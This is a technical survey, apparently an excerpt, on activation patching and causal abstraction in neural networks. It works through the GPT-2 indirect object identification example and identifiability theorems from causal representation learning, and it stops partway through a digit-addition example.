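# Activation patching and interchange interventions as evidence for a neural network's internal causal variables

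## Patching, hidden variables and the question of identification

Activation patching is a technique for finding which parts of a neural network are responsible for a given behavior. A neural network turns an input into an output through many intermediate numbers, called activations, which anyone with the network's files can read and overwrite during a run. To patch, a researcher runs the network on one input, replaces some of its activations with the values they took on another input, and measures the change in the output. The technique is a standard tool of mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to recover the algorithms inside trained networks. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) lists causal tracing, resample ablation, interchange intervention and causal mediation analysis as other names for it.

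Besides locating where a computation happens, researchers often want to use patching to show that the network tracks some quantity, such as which of two names has appeared twice, and uses it to choose its answer. They don't measure this quantity directly but infer it from the activations. Causal representation learning, a neighbouring branch of machine learning, studies when such inferences can succeed. Its theorems show that certain kinds of data, usually from interventions on the hidden variables, are enough to identify those variables. A patch is also an intervention, but it acts on activations, and its effect on the hidden variables is much less clear.

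### The network as a causal model

A structural causal model consists of variables together with a mechanism for each, a function that computes the variable from its parents. What makes the model causal is that one can replace a single mechanism, leave the rest alone and work out what follows. A trained network fits this definition without any idealisation. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, take the activations as the variables and the network's own arithmetic as the mechanisms. For a network with $L$ layers and input $x$,

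$$a^{(0)} = x, \qquad a^{(l)} = f^{(l)}(a^{(l-1)}) \ \text{ for } l = 1, \dots, L, \qquad y = a^{(L)},$$

where $a^{(l)}$ is the vector of activations at layer $l$ and $y$ is the output.

Causal models in medicine or economics usually give each variable a noise term as well, to stand for influences that nobody recorded. The networks at issue here have none, and Geiger and colleagues accordingly leave probability out of their theory. The input settles the value of every activation, so two unedited runs can differ only if their inputs differ. (A chatbot may still answer the same question in two ways, but that randomness enters afterwards, when a program draws the next word according to the scores the network has computed.)

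Overwriting an activation with a chosen number is then a hard intervention in the textbook sense. It replaces the activation's mechanism with a constant, and later layers compute from the new value. A soft intervention would replace the mechanism with a different function, so the activation could still depend on its parents.

In this sense, as Geiger and colleagues remark, we already know all the low-level causal facts about a network. But there are far too many for a person to take in, so researchers look for a high-level causal model, a small structural causal model with a few intelligible variables that faithfully describes what the network computes.

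### One patch, step by step

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how the language model GPT-2 small completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right continuation is "Mary". They called the task indirect object identification because the network has to name the recipient. They chose it partly because a simple algorithm solves it: list the names, drop the one that occurs twice, and output the one that remains.

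GPT-2 small outputs a score, called a logit, for each token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Wang and colleagues measured the logit of the recipient's name minus the logit of the giver's name. Over 100,000 sentences, this logit difference averaged 3.56, and the recipient's name had the higher logit 99.3% of the time.

Each of the model's 12 layers contains 12 attention heads, components that carry information from earlier positions in the text to later ones. Wang and colleagues traced most of the behaviour to 26 heads. Some of these, the Name Mover Heads, copy a name from the sentence to the output. Four others, the S-Inhibition Heads ("S" for subject), steer the Name Movers away from the name of the giver. A patch on the S-Inhibition Heads goes like this:

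1. Take the Mary and John sentence above as the base input. As the source input take the same sentence with Mary as the giver ("... Mary gave a drink to"), for which the right answer is "John".
2. Run the network on the source input and save the output vectors of the four heads. Together they count as one activation.
3. Run the network on the base input. When the computation reaches the four heads, write the saved vectors over theirs and let everything downstream proceed as usual.
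4. Read off the logit difference, still Mary minus John.

The patch changed the average in this experiment from 3.55 to −3.16. The network now favoured John almost as strongly as it had favoured Mary, although the base sentence was unchanged.

To compare patches with one another, researchers often rescale the result. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, use

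$$\frac{LD_{\text{patched}} - LD_{\text{base}}}{LD_{\text{source}} - LD_{\text{base}}},$$

where $LD$ is the logit difference. The ratio is 0 if the patch did nothing and 1 if it carried the output all the way to what the source input gives. If the source sentences in the example score the mirror image of the base sentences, −3.55, the patch on the S-Inhibition Heads comes to roughly 0.95. Zhang and Nanda went through the heads of GPT-2 small one at a time in this way, which yields a map of where the effects are large.

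Heimersheim and Nanda call the sentence that elicits the behaviour "clean" and the altered one "corrupted". Patching clean activations into a corrupted run tests whether they are sufficient to restore the behaviour, while patching corrupted activations into a clean run tests whether the clean activations they replace are necessary for it. The two tests can give different results. Suppose a component C responds only when A and B both carry the right signal. Restoring A alone in a corrupted run does not restore the behaviour, because B is still wrong, but corrupting A alone in a clean run breaks it. If the right signal from either A or B is enough for C to respond, restoring A alone restores the behaviour and corrupting A alone does not break it.

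The procedure has hardly changed since. *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts interpretability techniques for non-experts, still describes it as two prompts and three forward passes. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) still uses indirect object identification on GPT-2 small as its test case, because the answer is a single token and the sentences vary in controlled ways.

Wang and colleagues went on to ask what the S-Inhibition Heads transmit. They suspected two signals, one for the identity of the giver's name (the token signal) and one for the place where that name first occurred (the position signal). Both change when Mary becomes the giver. Swapping the order of the names in the opening clause changes only the position, and replacing both names with random ones makes the token signal irrelevant while the position stays the same. By combining such changes they built source sentences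 for six conditions and patched the same four heads each time. The average logit differences were:

| Token signal in the source | Original position signal | Inverted position signal |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| Unrelated | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| Inverted | 1.77 | −3.16 |

The formula $2.31\,S_{pos} + 0.99\,S_{tok}$ reproduces the six numbers with a mean error of 7% of the baseline, where $S_{pos}$ is the position signal (1 for original, −1 for inverted) and $S_{tok}$ is the token signal (1, 0 or −1).

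This result suggests that the network has two internal variables, but it doesn't establish that. Wang and colleagues overwrote the same vectors in all six conditions and varied only the sentence that supplied the replacement. The experiment therefore separates the signals by what causes them in the text and by how they affect the output. It doesn't show which part of the vectors carries which signal, or whether the network itself uses these two quantities or another pair from which they could be computed. Wang and colleagues say they don't completely know what the signals are. They guess that the position signal mostly encodes the distance between the two occurrences of the name, because source sentences with longer openings but the same distance barely changed the logit difference (3.56 before, 3.57 after).

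### Latent variables and identifiability

The token and position signals are latent variables: hypothesised quantities that nobody measures directly but that the measured activations encode. The standard formal treatment, as von Kügelgen, Besserve and colleagues (2023), in *Nonparametric Identifiability of Causal Representations from Unknown Interventions*, set it out, has two parts. The latent variables $V_1, \dots, V_n$ form a structural causal model of their own,

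$$V_i := f_i(V_{\text{pa}(i)}, U_i),$$

where $V_{\text{pa}(i)}$ are the parents of $V_i$ and $U_i$ is its noise term. A mixing function $f$ then turns the latent variables into the measured quantities, $X = f(V)$. In an image, $V$ might hold the positions of a few objects and $X$ the brightness of every pixel. Von Kügelgen and colleagues assume that $f$ has an inverse, so whoever knew $f$ could compute $V$ from $X$. The analyst knows neither.

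Can data settle the matter? That is the question of identifiability. Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023), in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*, call a model identifiable if two settings of its parameters that give the same distribution of observations must be the same setting:

$$P_{\theta_1} = P_{\theta_2} \implies \theta_1 = \theta_2.$$

Their simplest example of failed identification is a simulated coin. A computer draws a number from a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ and reports heads if the number is positive. The chance of heads depends only on the ratio $\mu/\sigma$, so someone who watches a billion tosses can estimate that ratio very precisely but cannot determine $\mu$ and $\sigma$ separately. The problem comes from the model and the kind of data, so a better estimation method would not help.

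With latent variables the classic failure is rotation. Let $s$ be a vector of $n$ independent latent variables, each normal with mean 0 and variance 1, and let the measurements be $x = Us$ for some rotation $U$. The density of the measurements is

$$p(x) = (2\pi)^{-n/2} \exp\!\left(-\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert U^{\top}x \rVert^2\right) = (2\pi)^{-n/2} \exp\!\left(-\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert x \rVert^2\right),$$

because a rotation does not change the length of a vector. $U$ has dropped out. Pretend for a moment that the position signal $p$ and the token signal $t$ were two such variables. Then $(p+t)/\sqrt{2}$ and $(p-t)/\sqrt{2}$ would also be independent, normal and of variance 1, and no amount of passively collected data would favour one pair over the other.

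The same problem arises with transformations far more general than rotations. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, give the example of an autoencoder, a pair of functions in which an encoder $r$ compresses the data into latent coordinates and a decoder $q$ reconstructs the data from them. For any invertible function $a$, applying $a^{-1}$ after the encoder and $a$ before the decoder changes the latent coordinates to $a^{-1}(r(x))$ but leaves the reconstruction unchanged, because $q(a(a^{-1}(r(x)))) = q(r(x))$. Fit to the data alone therefore can't distinguish the original latent variables from any invertible remixing of them. Von Kügelgen and colleagues point out a further problem when the latent variables cause one another. The whole model can be rewritten in terms of the noise terms $U_i$, which have no causal relations among themselves, so a causal graph with no arrows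 fits the data just as well.

Identifiability results nearly always narrow the answer only to an equivalence class, which is a set of answers that the available evidence cannot distinguish. Some classes are harmless. Von Kügelgen and colleagues aim to recover the latent variables up to their order and a separate invertible rescaling of each, which is no worse than not knowing whether a thermometer reads Celsius or Fahrenheit. A class that contains mixtures of variables is a more serious problem. If one member has a variable for position and another has a variable for position plus token, the evidence no longer supports the claim that the network has a position variable.

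Extra assumptions can shrink the class. Hyvärinen and colleagues report that the rotation problem disappears if the mixing is linear and the latent variables are independent and not normally distributed. With general nonlinear mixing and independent samples, the problem returns and is worse. In interpretability, the most popular assumption is sparsity. A sparse autoencoder rewrites activations as combinations of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Song (2026), in *Understanding Language Models 1*, regards sparsity as the constraint that selects one coordinate system out of infinitely many rotated alternatives. Joshi and colleagues are more cautious because several sparse decompositions can score about equally well, so sparsity helps but guarantees nothing by itself. The other remedy is to use different data, especially from interventions.

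### Who intervenes, and on what

Both fields use interventions, but the analyst has a different role in each. In causal representation learning, someone else or nature intervenes on the latent variables themselves, and the analyst sees only the resulting observations, such as photographs of a room taken before and after someone moved the lamp. In the setting of von Kügelgen and colleagues, the analyst doesn't know which variable changed, only that the photographs come from different conditions and that the same mixing function produced all of them.

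An interpretability researcher who intervenes on a network knows exactly which activation changed and to what value. The researcher also has the network's complete wiring and can inspect every other activation afterwards. Geiger and colleagues emphasize this advantage because nobody can measure and manipulate the small-scale variables of the weather, a brain or an economy so precisely. But the researcher does not have the alignment map, the function that specifies which part of the activations encodes which high-level variable. Inspecting individual neurons is not enough to find it, because a network may represent a feature as a combination of many neurons, and one neuron may take part in several features (Bereska and Gavves, 2024, *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*).

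| | Causal representation learning | Interpretability |
|---|---|---|
| What the intervention acts on | Latent variables | Activation coordinates |
| Who intervenes | Someone else, often on an unknown target | The analyst, on a known target |
| What the analyst observes | A mixture of the latent variables | Every activation and the output |
| What the analyst lacks | The latent variables, their causal graph and the mixing function | The map from coordinates to variables |

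The interpretability researcher plainly knows more, but the theorems of causal representation learning concern interventions on latent variables. Whether an edit to some coordinates is an intervention on one latent variable depends on the alignment map, which the edits are supposed to reveal. The latent variables here are the ones the network computes with, and Joshi and colleagues note that these may differ from the factors in the outside world that generate its data.

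Researchers disagree about how much edits to activations can establish about such variables. Geiger and colleagues represent the view that they can establish a great deal. On this view, if swaps inside the network change its output in the way a high-level causal model predicts for the same swaps, that is evidence that the network implements the model. A second view is that successful swaps leave the variables undetermined. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) found that several algorithms can pass the same causal tests, using networks small enough to check exhaustively. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved, under assumptions they consider reasonable, that a sufficiently flexible alignment map can match any network to any algorithm. A third view is that nobody needs a unique set of variables. *Your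 causal variables are irreducibly subjective* argues that choosing them is a subjective step that comes before causal inference. On this view, a choice can be justified by the predictions and control it makes possible.

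## What is proved when the hidden variables themselves are intervened on

The theorems of causal representation learning start from a more favourable situation than activation patching does, because something really has changed a latent variable. The data usually come as several datasets, called environments: an observational one, in which nobody intervened, and others in which an intervention changed the mechanism of one latent variable and left the rest alone. The datasets are unpaired: no photograph in one has a counterpart in another that shows the same room with only the lamp moved. The analyst can therefore compare distributions but not individual observations. (Paired observations carry more information and have theorems of their own.)

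The theorems distinguish two kinds of hard intervention, both of which cut the variable off from its parents. A do-intervention fixes the variable at a single value in every sample. A stochastic hard intervention gives it fresh random values, which is what "perfect" means in most of the literature.

### A proof for two latent variables

Squires, Seigal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Causal Disentanglement via Interventions*, proved the basic result for any number of latent variables, provided that the mixing function and the latent mechanisms are both linear. With two variables the argument is short. Let $V_1$ be a cause of $V_2$:

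$$V_1 = \sigma_1 \varepsilon_1, \qquad V_2 = a V_1 + \sigma_2 \varepsilon_2,$$

where the noise terms $\varepsilon_1$ and $\varepsilon_2$ are independent with mean 0 and variance 1. The analyst measures $X = GV$ for an unknown invertible $2 \times 2$ matrix $G$. Undoing the mixing gives $V_1 = h_1^{\top}X$ and $V_2 = h_2^{\top}X$, where $h_1^{\top}$ and $h_2^{\top}$ are the rows of $G^{-1}$. To find the latent variables is to find these two directions.

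Let $\Theta_0$ be the inverse of the covariance matrix of $X$ in the observational data. It has one term for each mechanism:

$$\Theta_0 = \frac{1}{\sigma_1^2}\, h_1 h_1^{\top} + \frac{1}{\sigma_2^2}\,(h_2 - a h_1)(h_2 - a h_1)^{\top}.$$

Many other pairs of vectors give the same sum, which is the rotation problem again. Now suppose an intervention on $V_1$ changes its standard deviation from $\sigma_1$ to $s_1$. Only the first term of the sum changes, so

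$$\Theta_1 - \Theta_0 = \left(\frac{1}{s_1^2} - \frac{1}{\sigma_1^2}\right) h_1 h_1^{\top}.$$

Every column of this matrix is a multiple of $h_1$, so the analyst can find the direction of $V_1$ by computing the left-hand side from the data.

A perfect intervention on $V_2$ replaces its mechanism with $V_2 = s_2 \varepsilon_2$. This time the difference is

$$\Theta_2 - \Theta_0 = \frac{1}{s_2^2}\, h_2 h_2^{\top} - \frac{1}{\sigma_2^2}\,(h_2 - a h_1)(h_2 - a h_1)^{\top}.$$

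If $a \neq 0$, this matrix has rank 2, whereas the difference for $V_1$ has rank 1. We can therefore tell from the ranks which dataset came from intervening on the cause and which from intervening on the effect.

It remains to find $h_2$. In the dataset where $V_2$ received fresh random values, $V_1$ and $V_2$ are independent. For any direction $w = \alpha h_1 + \beta h_2$, the covariance of $w^{\top}X$ with $h_1^{\top}X$ in that dataset is $\alpha\sigma_1^2$, which is zero only if $\alpha = 0$. The direction uncorrelated with $V_1$ is therefore $h_2$, up to scale. If $a = 0$, both differences have rank 1 and give the two directions directly, as long as each intervention changed its variable's variance. Every step used only covariances of the measured data, so any two models that fit all three datasets must agree on both directions, up to scale and the labelling of the variables.

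An example of Squires and colleagues, with the two variables renamed, supplies numbers. Let both noise variances be 1, let $V_2 = -V_1 + \varepsilon_2$, and let the measurements be $X_1 = 2V_1 - 2V_2$ and $X_2 = -V_1 + 2V_2$. An intervention cuts the variance of $V_1$ to $1/4$. Then

$$\Theta_1 - \Theta_0 = \begin{bmatrix} 3 & 3 \\ 3 & 3 \end{bmatrix},$$

so $V_1$ is proportional to $X_1 + X_2$. These two datasets do not determine $V_2$, however. The variables $V_1$ and $\varepsilon_2$, which are independent, give the same covariances in both datasets if the mixing is $X_1 = 4V_1 - 2\varepsilon_2$ and $X_2 = -3V_1 + 2\varepsilon_2$. Add a third dataset in which $V_2$ is drawn independently with variance 1. There the combination uncorrelated with $X_1 + X_2$ is $X_1 + 2X_2$, which equals $2V_2$.

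Squires and colleagues showed that observational data and one perfect intervention on each of $d$ latent variables are enough to recover the variables and their causal graph up to order and scale. Their algorithm starts with the variables that have no parents, removes the directions it has found, and repeats. They also showed that fewer than $d$ interventions are not enough in the worst case. When the analyst can measure the variables directly, $d-1$ are enough, so not knowing the mixing function requires one more intervention.

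A theorem of this kind assumes unlimited data. When Squires and colleagues ran simulations with five latent variables, their estimates improved as the sample grew from 2,500 to 250,000. They also built a more realistic simulation from measurements of lung cancer cells. The causal effects in this simulation were weaker, and they ran it with between one million and 100 million samples.

### What soft interventions leave mixed

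Suppose the intervention on $V_2$ is soft and only weakens the influence of $V_1$, changing the coefficient from $a$ to $a'$. For any number $c$, the rival variable $V_2' = V_2 + cV_1$ has coefficient $a + c$ on $V_1$ before the intervention and $a' + c$ afterwards. This change is also a soft intervention on a variable caused by $V_1$, so the data are no evidence for $V_2$ over $V_2'$. The last step of the proof fails because $V_1$ and $V_2$ never become independent.

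With more variables, each latent can remain entangled with all of its ancestors in the causal graph. The analyst learns each variable's ancestors, but not always which arrows are direct. Squires and colleagues proved that no better result is possible for linear Gaussian latent models. *Score-based Causal Representation Learning* (Varici, Acartürk and colleagues, 2024) later showed that, with linear mixing, one soft intervention per variable is enough to recover this much for any form of latent mechanism, subject to a condition on how much each intervention changes. If a network's hidden variables were a position signal and a token signal, and one caused the other, data of this kind could identify the effect only as itself plus some unknown amount of the cause.

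Nonlinear latent mechanisms can reduce the entanglement. In the chain $V_1 \to V_2 \to V_3$, we can again replace $V_2$ with $V_2' = V_2 + cV_1$. $V_3$ depended only on $V_2$ before, but in the new coordinates it depends on both $V_2'$ and $V_1$. This adds an arrow from $V_1$ to $V_3$ that the true graph lacks, which reveals the substitution. If $V_1$ were already a parent of $V_3$, the substitution would add no arrow and could not be detected this way.

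Varici and colleagues therefore say that $V_1$ surrounds $V_2$ when $V_1$ is a parent of $V_2$ and of every child of $V_2$. If the latent mechanisms are nonlinear enough, one soft intervention per variable recovers the exact graph, and each recovered latent can be mixed only with the parents that surround it. In the chain, $V_2$ is recovered without any of $V_1$ mixed in. $V_3$ has no children that could reveal a substitution, so its recovered version can still contain some of $V_2$. Varici and colleagues credit Jin and Syrgkanis (2023) with proving that, under mild conditions, soft interventions on single variables cannot do better.

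### How much an intervention has to change

In the proof above, the intervention on $V_1$ had to change its variance, since otherwise $\Theta_1 - \Theta_0$ would be zero. For a variable with parents, changing the variance is not enough. Suppose an intervention on $V_2$ changes the size of its noise but keeps the coefficient $a$. Then $\Theta_2 - \Theta_0$ is a multiple of $(h_2 - ah_1)(h_2 - ah_1)^{\top}$, which has rank 1, and the direction $h_2 - ah_1$ corresponds to the noise term $V_2 - aV_1$. An analyst who followed the recipe would conclude that the two latent variables have no causal connection.

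*Learning Linear Causal Representations from Interventions under General Nonlinear Mixing* (Buchholz, Rajendran and colleagues, 2023) calls such a change a pure noise intervention. It proves that if all the interventions are of this type, every causal graph is compatible with the data.

Shift interventions can also fail to determine the causal order. *Identifiability Guarantees for Causal Disentanglement from Soft Interventions* (Zhang, Squires and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which $V_1$ has mean 0 and variance 1, and $V_2$ equals $V_1$ plus independent noise of variance 1. One intervention adds 1 to $V_1$ and another adds 1 to $V_2$. The same data can be described with the variables $W_1 = V_2$ and $W_2 = V_2 - V_1$. The shift of $V_1$ raises $V_2$ by the same amount, so it changes $W_1$ but not $W_2$. The shift of $V_2$ changes $W_2$ and, through it, $W_1$. Both descriptions fit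 all three datasets exactly, but the target of the first intervention is the cause in the original description and the effect in the new one.

Zhang and colleagues require that no linear combination with variables unaffected by an intervention can cancel the intervention's effect on its target or on certain children of the target. Under that condition, they obtained guarantees for soft interventions with polynomial mixing. In general, the latent variables stay mixed with their ancestors, though Varici and colleagues note a stronger result when the causal graph is a polytree, which has no loops even if the direction of the arrows is ignored.

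### Mixing functions that are not linear

The covariance argument fails once the mixing function bends the latent space, but its main idea survives in a comparison of probability densities. Suppose an intervention changes the mechanism of $V_i$ from $p_i$ to $\tilde p_i$. For a measurement $x$ with latent values $v = f^{-1}(x)$,

$$\log p_X^{\text{int}}(x) - \log p_X^{\text{obs}}(x) = \log \tilde p_i(v_i \mid v_{\text{pa}(i)}) - \log p_i(v_i \mid v_{\text{pa}(i)}).$$

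The mixing function stretches or compresses each region equally in both environments, so that factor cancels, as do the mechanisms of all the variables other than the target. The left-hand side involves only measured data, and the right-hand side depends only on the target and its parents.

Varici and colleagues work with the gradient of this expression, which is the difference between the two score functions (the gradients of the log-densities). They look for a way of decoding the measurements that makes these differences involve as few latent coordinates as possible. Yi, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Modulation Models*, showed that the same log-ratio underlies the theorems of Squires, Buchholz, von Kügelgen, Varici and their colleagues. In the paper's framework, two models that agree on the observed environments must be related by a transformation of latent space that preserves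 these log-ratios. The assumptions of each theorem then determine which transformations can preserve the log-ratios.

If the latent variables follow a linear Gaussian model, the log-ratio is a quadratic function of them, and a new form of the rank argument applies. Buchholz and colleagues used this to allow almost any smooth, invertible mixing function while still needing only one perfect intervention per variable. The order and scale of the variables again remain undetermined. In a simulation with five latent variables and 100 measured ones, the average correlation between recovered and true variables was 0.99, against 0.59 for a standard variational autoencoder. With images of ten balls, whose positions were the latent variables, their method's average correlation was 0.89. When the interventions did not shift the mean, the algorithm often missed the best solution, even though the theorem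 still applies and that solution is unique up to order and scale.

Von Kügelgen and colleagues dropped the restriction on the latent model as well. Their price is a second intervention on each variable, because a single perfect intervention leaves a log-ratio that still involves the parents through the old mechanism. If two perfect interventions give $V_i$ the densities $\tilde p_i$ and $\tilde{\tilde p}_i$, their ratio $r_i(v_i)$ depends on $v_i$ and nothing else. Suppose a rival model with latent variables $Z_1, \dots, Z_n$ fits the same data and attributes both interventions to its variable $Z_j$. The ratio of measured densities is the same under both models, so

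$$s_j(z_j) = r_i(v_i),$$

where $s_j$ is the rival's own ratio. Differentiate both sides with respect to any other rival variable $z_l$. The left-hand side gives 0 and the right-hand side gives

$$r_i'(v_i)\,\frac{\partial v_i}{\partial z_l}.$$

If $r_i'$ is never zero, $v_i$ cannot depend on $z_l$. The true variable $V_i$ is then a function of $Z_j$ alone, and the rival model recovers it up to a possibly nonlinear rescaling.

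Requiring that $r_i'$ is never zero is the nonlinear counterpart of requiring sufficient change. Two normal distributions with equal variances and different means meet this requirement. If the two interventions give identical densities over some region for more than one variable, a rival model can mix those variables inside the region without changing any dataset. Varici and colleagues allow exceptions at isolated values. They also show that, when observational data are available, the analyst need not know which two environments share a target, and the latent distribution need not be free of accidental cancellations between causal paths. According to Varici and colleagues, Jin and Syrgkanis have a parallel result for two soft interventions per variable, which recovers the graph but leaves the latents mixed with their surrounding parents.

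For exactly two latent variables, von Kügelgen and colleagues need only observational data and one perfect intervention on each variable. Their argument resembles the linear proof. The cause has no parents, so a single log-ratio identifies it, and the independence of the two variables under the other intervention then isolates the effect. But without linearity, a rival model might swap the targets, so that the intervention on $V_1$ counts as an intervention on the rival's second variable. They proved that such a model can fit only if the ratio $\tilde p_2(v_2)/p_2(v_2 \mid v_1)$ has the same distribution in the observational data as after the intervention on $V_1$. They assume that the data contain no such coincidence, which seems reasonable for unrelated mechanisms.

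None of these results shows that the second intervention is always necessary for larger graphs. In an experiment by von Kügelgen and colleagues with three variables, one intervention on each, and a known causal order, the model with the correct intervention targets generally fitted best and approximately recovered the variables.

### Fixing a variable at a single value

A deterministic do-intervention puts all of a variable's probability on one point, so the variable no longer has a density, and a log-ratio with the observational density does not exist. Yi and colleagues therefore state that their framework excludes these interventions.

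Buchholz and colleagues showed that, with general nonlinear mixing, their result fails if do-interventions are allowed, and the analyst can no longer recover the latents even up to a linear transformation. Linear mixing does not have this problem. The difference makes sense geometrically, because under a do-intervention the analyst sees one slice of latent space, where $V_i$ has the chosen value, and a sufficiently flexible mixing function can bend outside that slice.

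A restriction on the mixing function makes the slice informative. *Interventional Causal Representation Learning* (Ahuja, Mahajan and colleagues, 2022) assumes that this function is an invertible polynomial of finite degree. The proof uses the support of the latent variables (the set of values they can take) and doesn't require their densities.

One latent variable $v$ with a quadratic mixing function illustrates the first of the proof's two steps. If another variable $\hat v$ also reproduces the data through a quadratic function, then $\hat v$ and $\hat v^2$ must both be polynomials in $v$ of degree at most two. If $\hat v$ had degree two, $\hat v^2$ would have degree four, so $\hat v$ must be a linear function of $v$ plus a constant. In general, each recovered coordinate is a weighted sum of the true latents plus a constant.

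The second step uses the intervention by requiring one recovered coordinate to stay constant throughout the do-dataset. In that dataset, $V_i$ is fixed while the other latents still vary in every direction, so any weight on another latent would make the coordinate vary. All those weights must therefore be zero, and the coordinate equals $V_i$ up to shift and scale. The argument does not depend on the distribution of the latents or on their causal graph, which may even contain cycles. It also does not require a physical intervention, since selecting only the images with one particular background colour produces such a dataset.

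Ahuja and colleagues also cover imperfect interventions that weaken the parents' influence until the target's range no longer depends on its ancestors. For example, if one ball normally confines another to part of a box, the intervention must let the second ball reach the whole box. Data from these interventions separate the latents into blocks. A recovered coordinate may still combine several latents, but certain other coordinates contain none of those latents.

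With general mixing, do-interventions recover the hidden variables only approximately and require many different fixed values for each variable. In experiments by Ahuja and colleagues on images of two balls, the average correlation with the true coordinates was between 33% and 43% with one do-intervention per variable. It rose to between 77% and 88% with five, then levelled off.

The requirement of densities, or at least of a support with some volume, affects more than do-interventions. Inside a network, each quantity is an exact function of earlier ones. If $V_2$ depended on $V_1$ alone, every pair of values would lie on a curve, so the pair would have no joint density. The inputs would have to cause some variation in $V_2$ that $V_1$ does not determine. A variable with only two possible values, such as which of two names comes first, has no density either, so none of the theorems above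 for nonlinear mixing applies to it directly.

### Interventions on several variables at once

Most of these theorems assume that each intervention changes exactly one latent variable. *Identifying Linearly-Mixed Causal Representations from Multi-Node Interventions* (2023) relaxes this assumption for linear mixing and do-interventions. Its method looks for coordinates in which as few dimensions as possible vary. A do-intervention on three latents holds all three constant, but a coordinate that combines one of them with an untouched latent still varies. The sets of targets must be diverse enough for this to work. If two latents are always fixed together, for example, their sum is constant in exactly the same datasets as they are, so the method can't distinguish the sum from either latent.

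The restriction to linear mixing is less limiting than it might seem, because other methods, including the first step of the proof by Ahuja and colleagues, reduce nonlinear problems to linear ones. *Identifying Linearly-Mixed Causal Representations from Multi-Node Interventions* proposes its result as a module to apply after them. Yi and colleagues list later work on multi-node interventions with unknown targets, again with linear mixing.

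Yi and colleagues also consider interventions that cover only part of the latent space. In their main example, each environment tilts the latent distribution in some direction. If the tilts don't span the whole space, the data determine the latents within the spanned part, up to a linear transformation and a shift. In the remaining directions, another model can transform the latents arbitrarily and still fit the data equally well.

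Predicting the effect of a new combination of interventions doesn't always require finding the hidden variables. If two interventions have different targets, the log-ratio for both together is the sum of their separate log-ratios. Two models that make the same predictions for each intervention alone must therefore make the same prediction for the pair. Varici and colleagues use this additivity to predict unseen combinations directly from the scores of the measured data, without recovering the latent variables.

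The main results for interventions on one latent at a time all assume that the mixing function is invertible and the same in every environment. Each result also has its own version of the sufficient-change or support conditions.

| Intervention | Mixing | Latent model | Number per latent | Remaining ambiguity | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do | Polynomial | Any | One | Order, shift and scale | Ahuja and colleagues |
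| Do | General | Any | Many | Order and rescaling, approximately | Ahuja and colleagues |
| Imperfect, range independent of ancestors | Polynomial | Any | One | Linear mixing within blocks | Ahuja and colleagues |
| Perfect | Linear | Linear | One | Order and scale | Squires and colleagues |
| Perfect | Linear | Any | One | Order and scale | Varici and colleagues |
| Soft | Linear | Any | One | Mixing with ancestors | Varici and colleagues |
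| Soft | Linear | Sufficiently nonlinear | One | Mixing with surrounding parents | Varici and colleagues |
| Soft | Polynomial | Nonlinear | One | Mixing with ancestors | Zhang and colleagues |
| Perfect | General | Linear Gaussian | One | Order and scale | Buchholz and colleagues |
| Perfect | General | Any, two latents | One | Order and nonlinear rescaling | von Kügelgen and colleagues |
| Perfect | General | Any | Two, known to share a target | Order and nonlinear rescaling | von Kügelgen and colleagues |
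| Perfect | General | Any | Two, pairing unknown | Order and nonlinear rescaling | Varici and colleagues |

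## The case that swapping activations can establish a network's variables

Atticus Geiger, Thomas Icard, Christopher Potts and their colleagues start with a proposed high-level causal model and test it with swaps, whereas causal representation learning starts from data. If interventions on the network always have the same effects as the corresponding interventions on the high-level model, the high-level model is a causal abstraction of the network. This approach needs no assumptions about how the hidden variables are distributed, but it needs a hypothesis specific enough to predict the outcome of every swap.

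### Swapping and abstracting in either order

An interchange intervention has the same definition for a network as for a high-level model. Let $M$ be either one. Run $M$ on a source input $s$ and record the value $X(s)$ of some variable, or set of variables, $X$. Then run $M$ on a base input $b$ while holding $X$ at the recorded value. The resulting setting of all the variables in $M$ is

$$M_{X \leftarrow X(s)}(b).$$

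In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger and colleagues connect a network $N$ to a high-level model $H$ through an alignment map. The map gives each high-level variable $V$ its own set of activations $A$, together with a function that translates values of $A$ into values of $V$. These functions combine into a single function $\tau$, which turns a complete state of the network into a complete setting of the high-level model. (It also translates the inputs.) $H$ is an abstraction of $N$ under this map if, for every base and source,

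$$\tau\big(N_{A \leftarrow A(s)}(b)\big) = H_{V \leftarrow V(\tau(s))}\big(\tau(b)\big).$$

We can swap activations in the network and then translate the result into the high-level model's terms, or translate the two inputs first and then swap the variable in the high-level model. Both procedures must give the same result, including when we swap several variables at once from different sources.

Nobody knows in advance how to translate a network's intermediate activations into values of a high-level variable, so Geiger and colleagues derive the translation from ordinary runs. If an input sets the activations $A$ to $a$ in the network and the variable $V$ to $v$ in the high-level model, then $a$ translates to $v$. If two inputs produce the same $a$ but different values of $V$, no translation exists and the hypothesis fails before any swap. Values of $A$ that no input produces have no translation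 either, so the programme swaps in values from real runs rather than arbitrary constants.

For a small hand-built network that compares four shapes, Geiger and colleagues checked every case: 81 inputs, 6,561 pairs of base and source, and 531,441 combinations of a base with two sources. A language model has far too many possible inputs for this, so researchers test a sample.

### Adding three digits

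In *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) explain the method with a network that reads three digits $x$, $y$ and $z$ and outputs their sum. The high-level model computes a partial sum $S = x + y$ and then outputs $S + z$. The hypothesis is that some location $L$ in the network encodes $S$.

With $(1, 2, 3)$ as the base and $(4, 5, 6)$ as the source, the high-level model computes $S = 9$ on the source. Putting this value into the base run gives $9 + 3 = 12$, whereas the unedited base gives 6. So the hypothesis predicts that the network will output 12 if we save the activations at $L$ from the source run and write them into the base run. The 1,000 possible inputs give a million ordered pairs to test.

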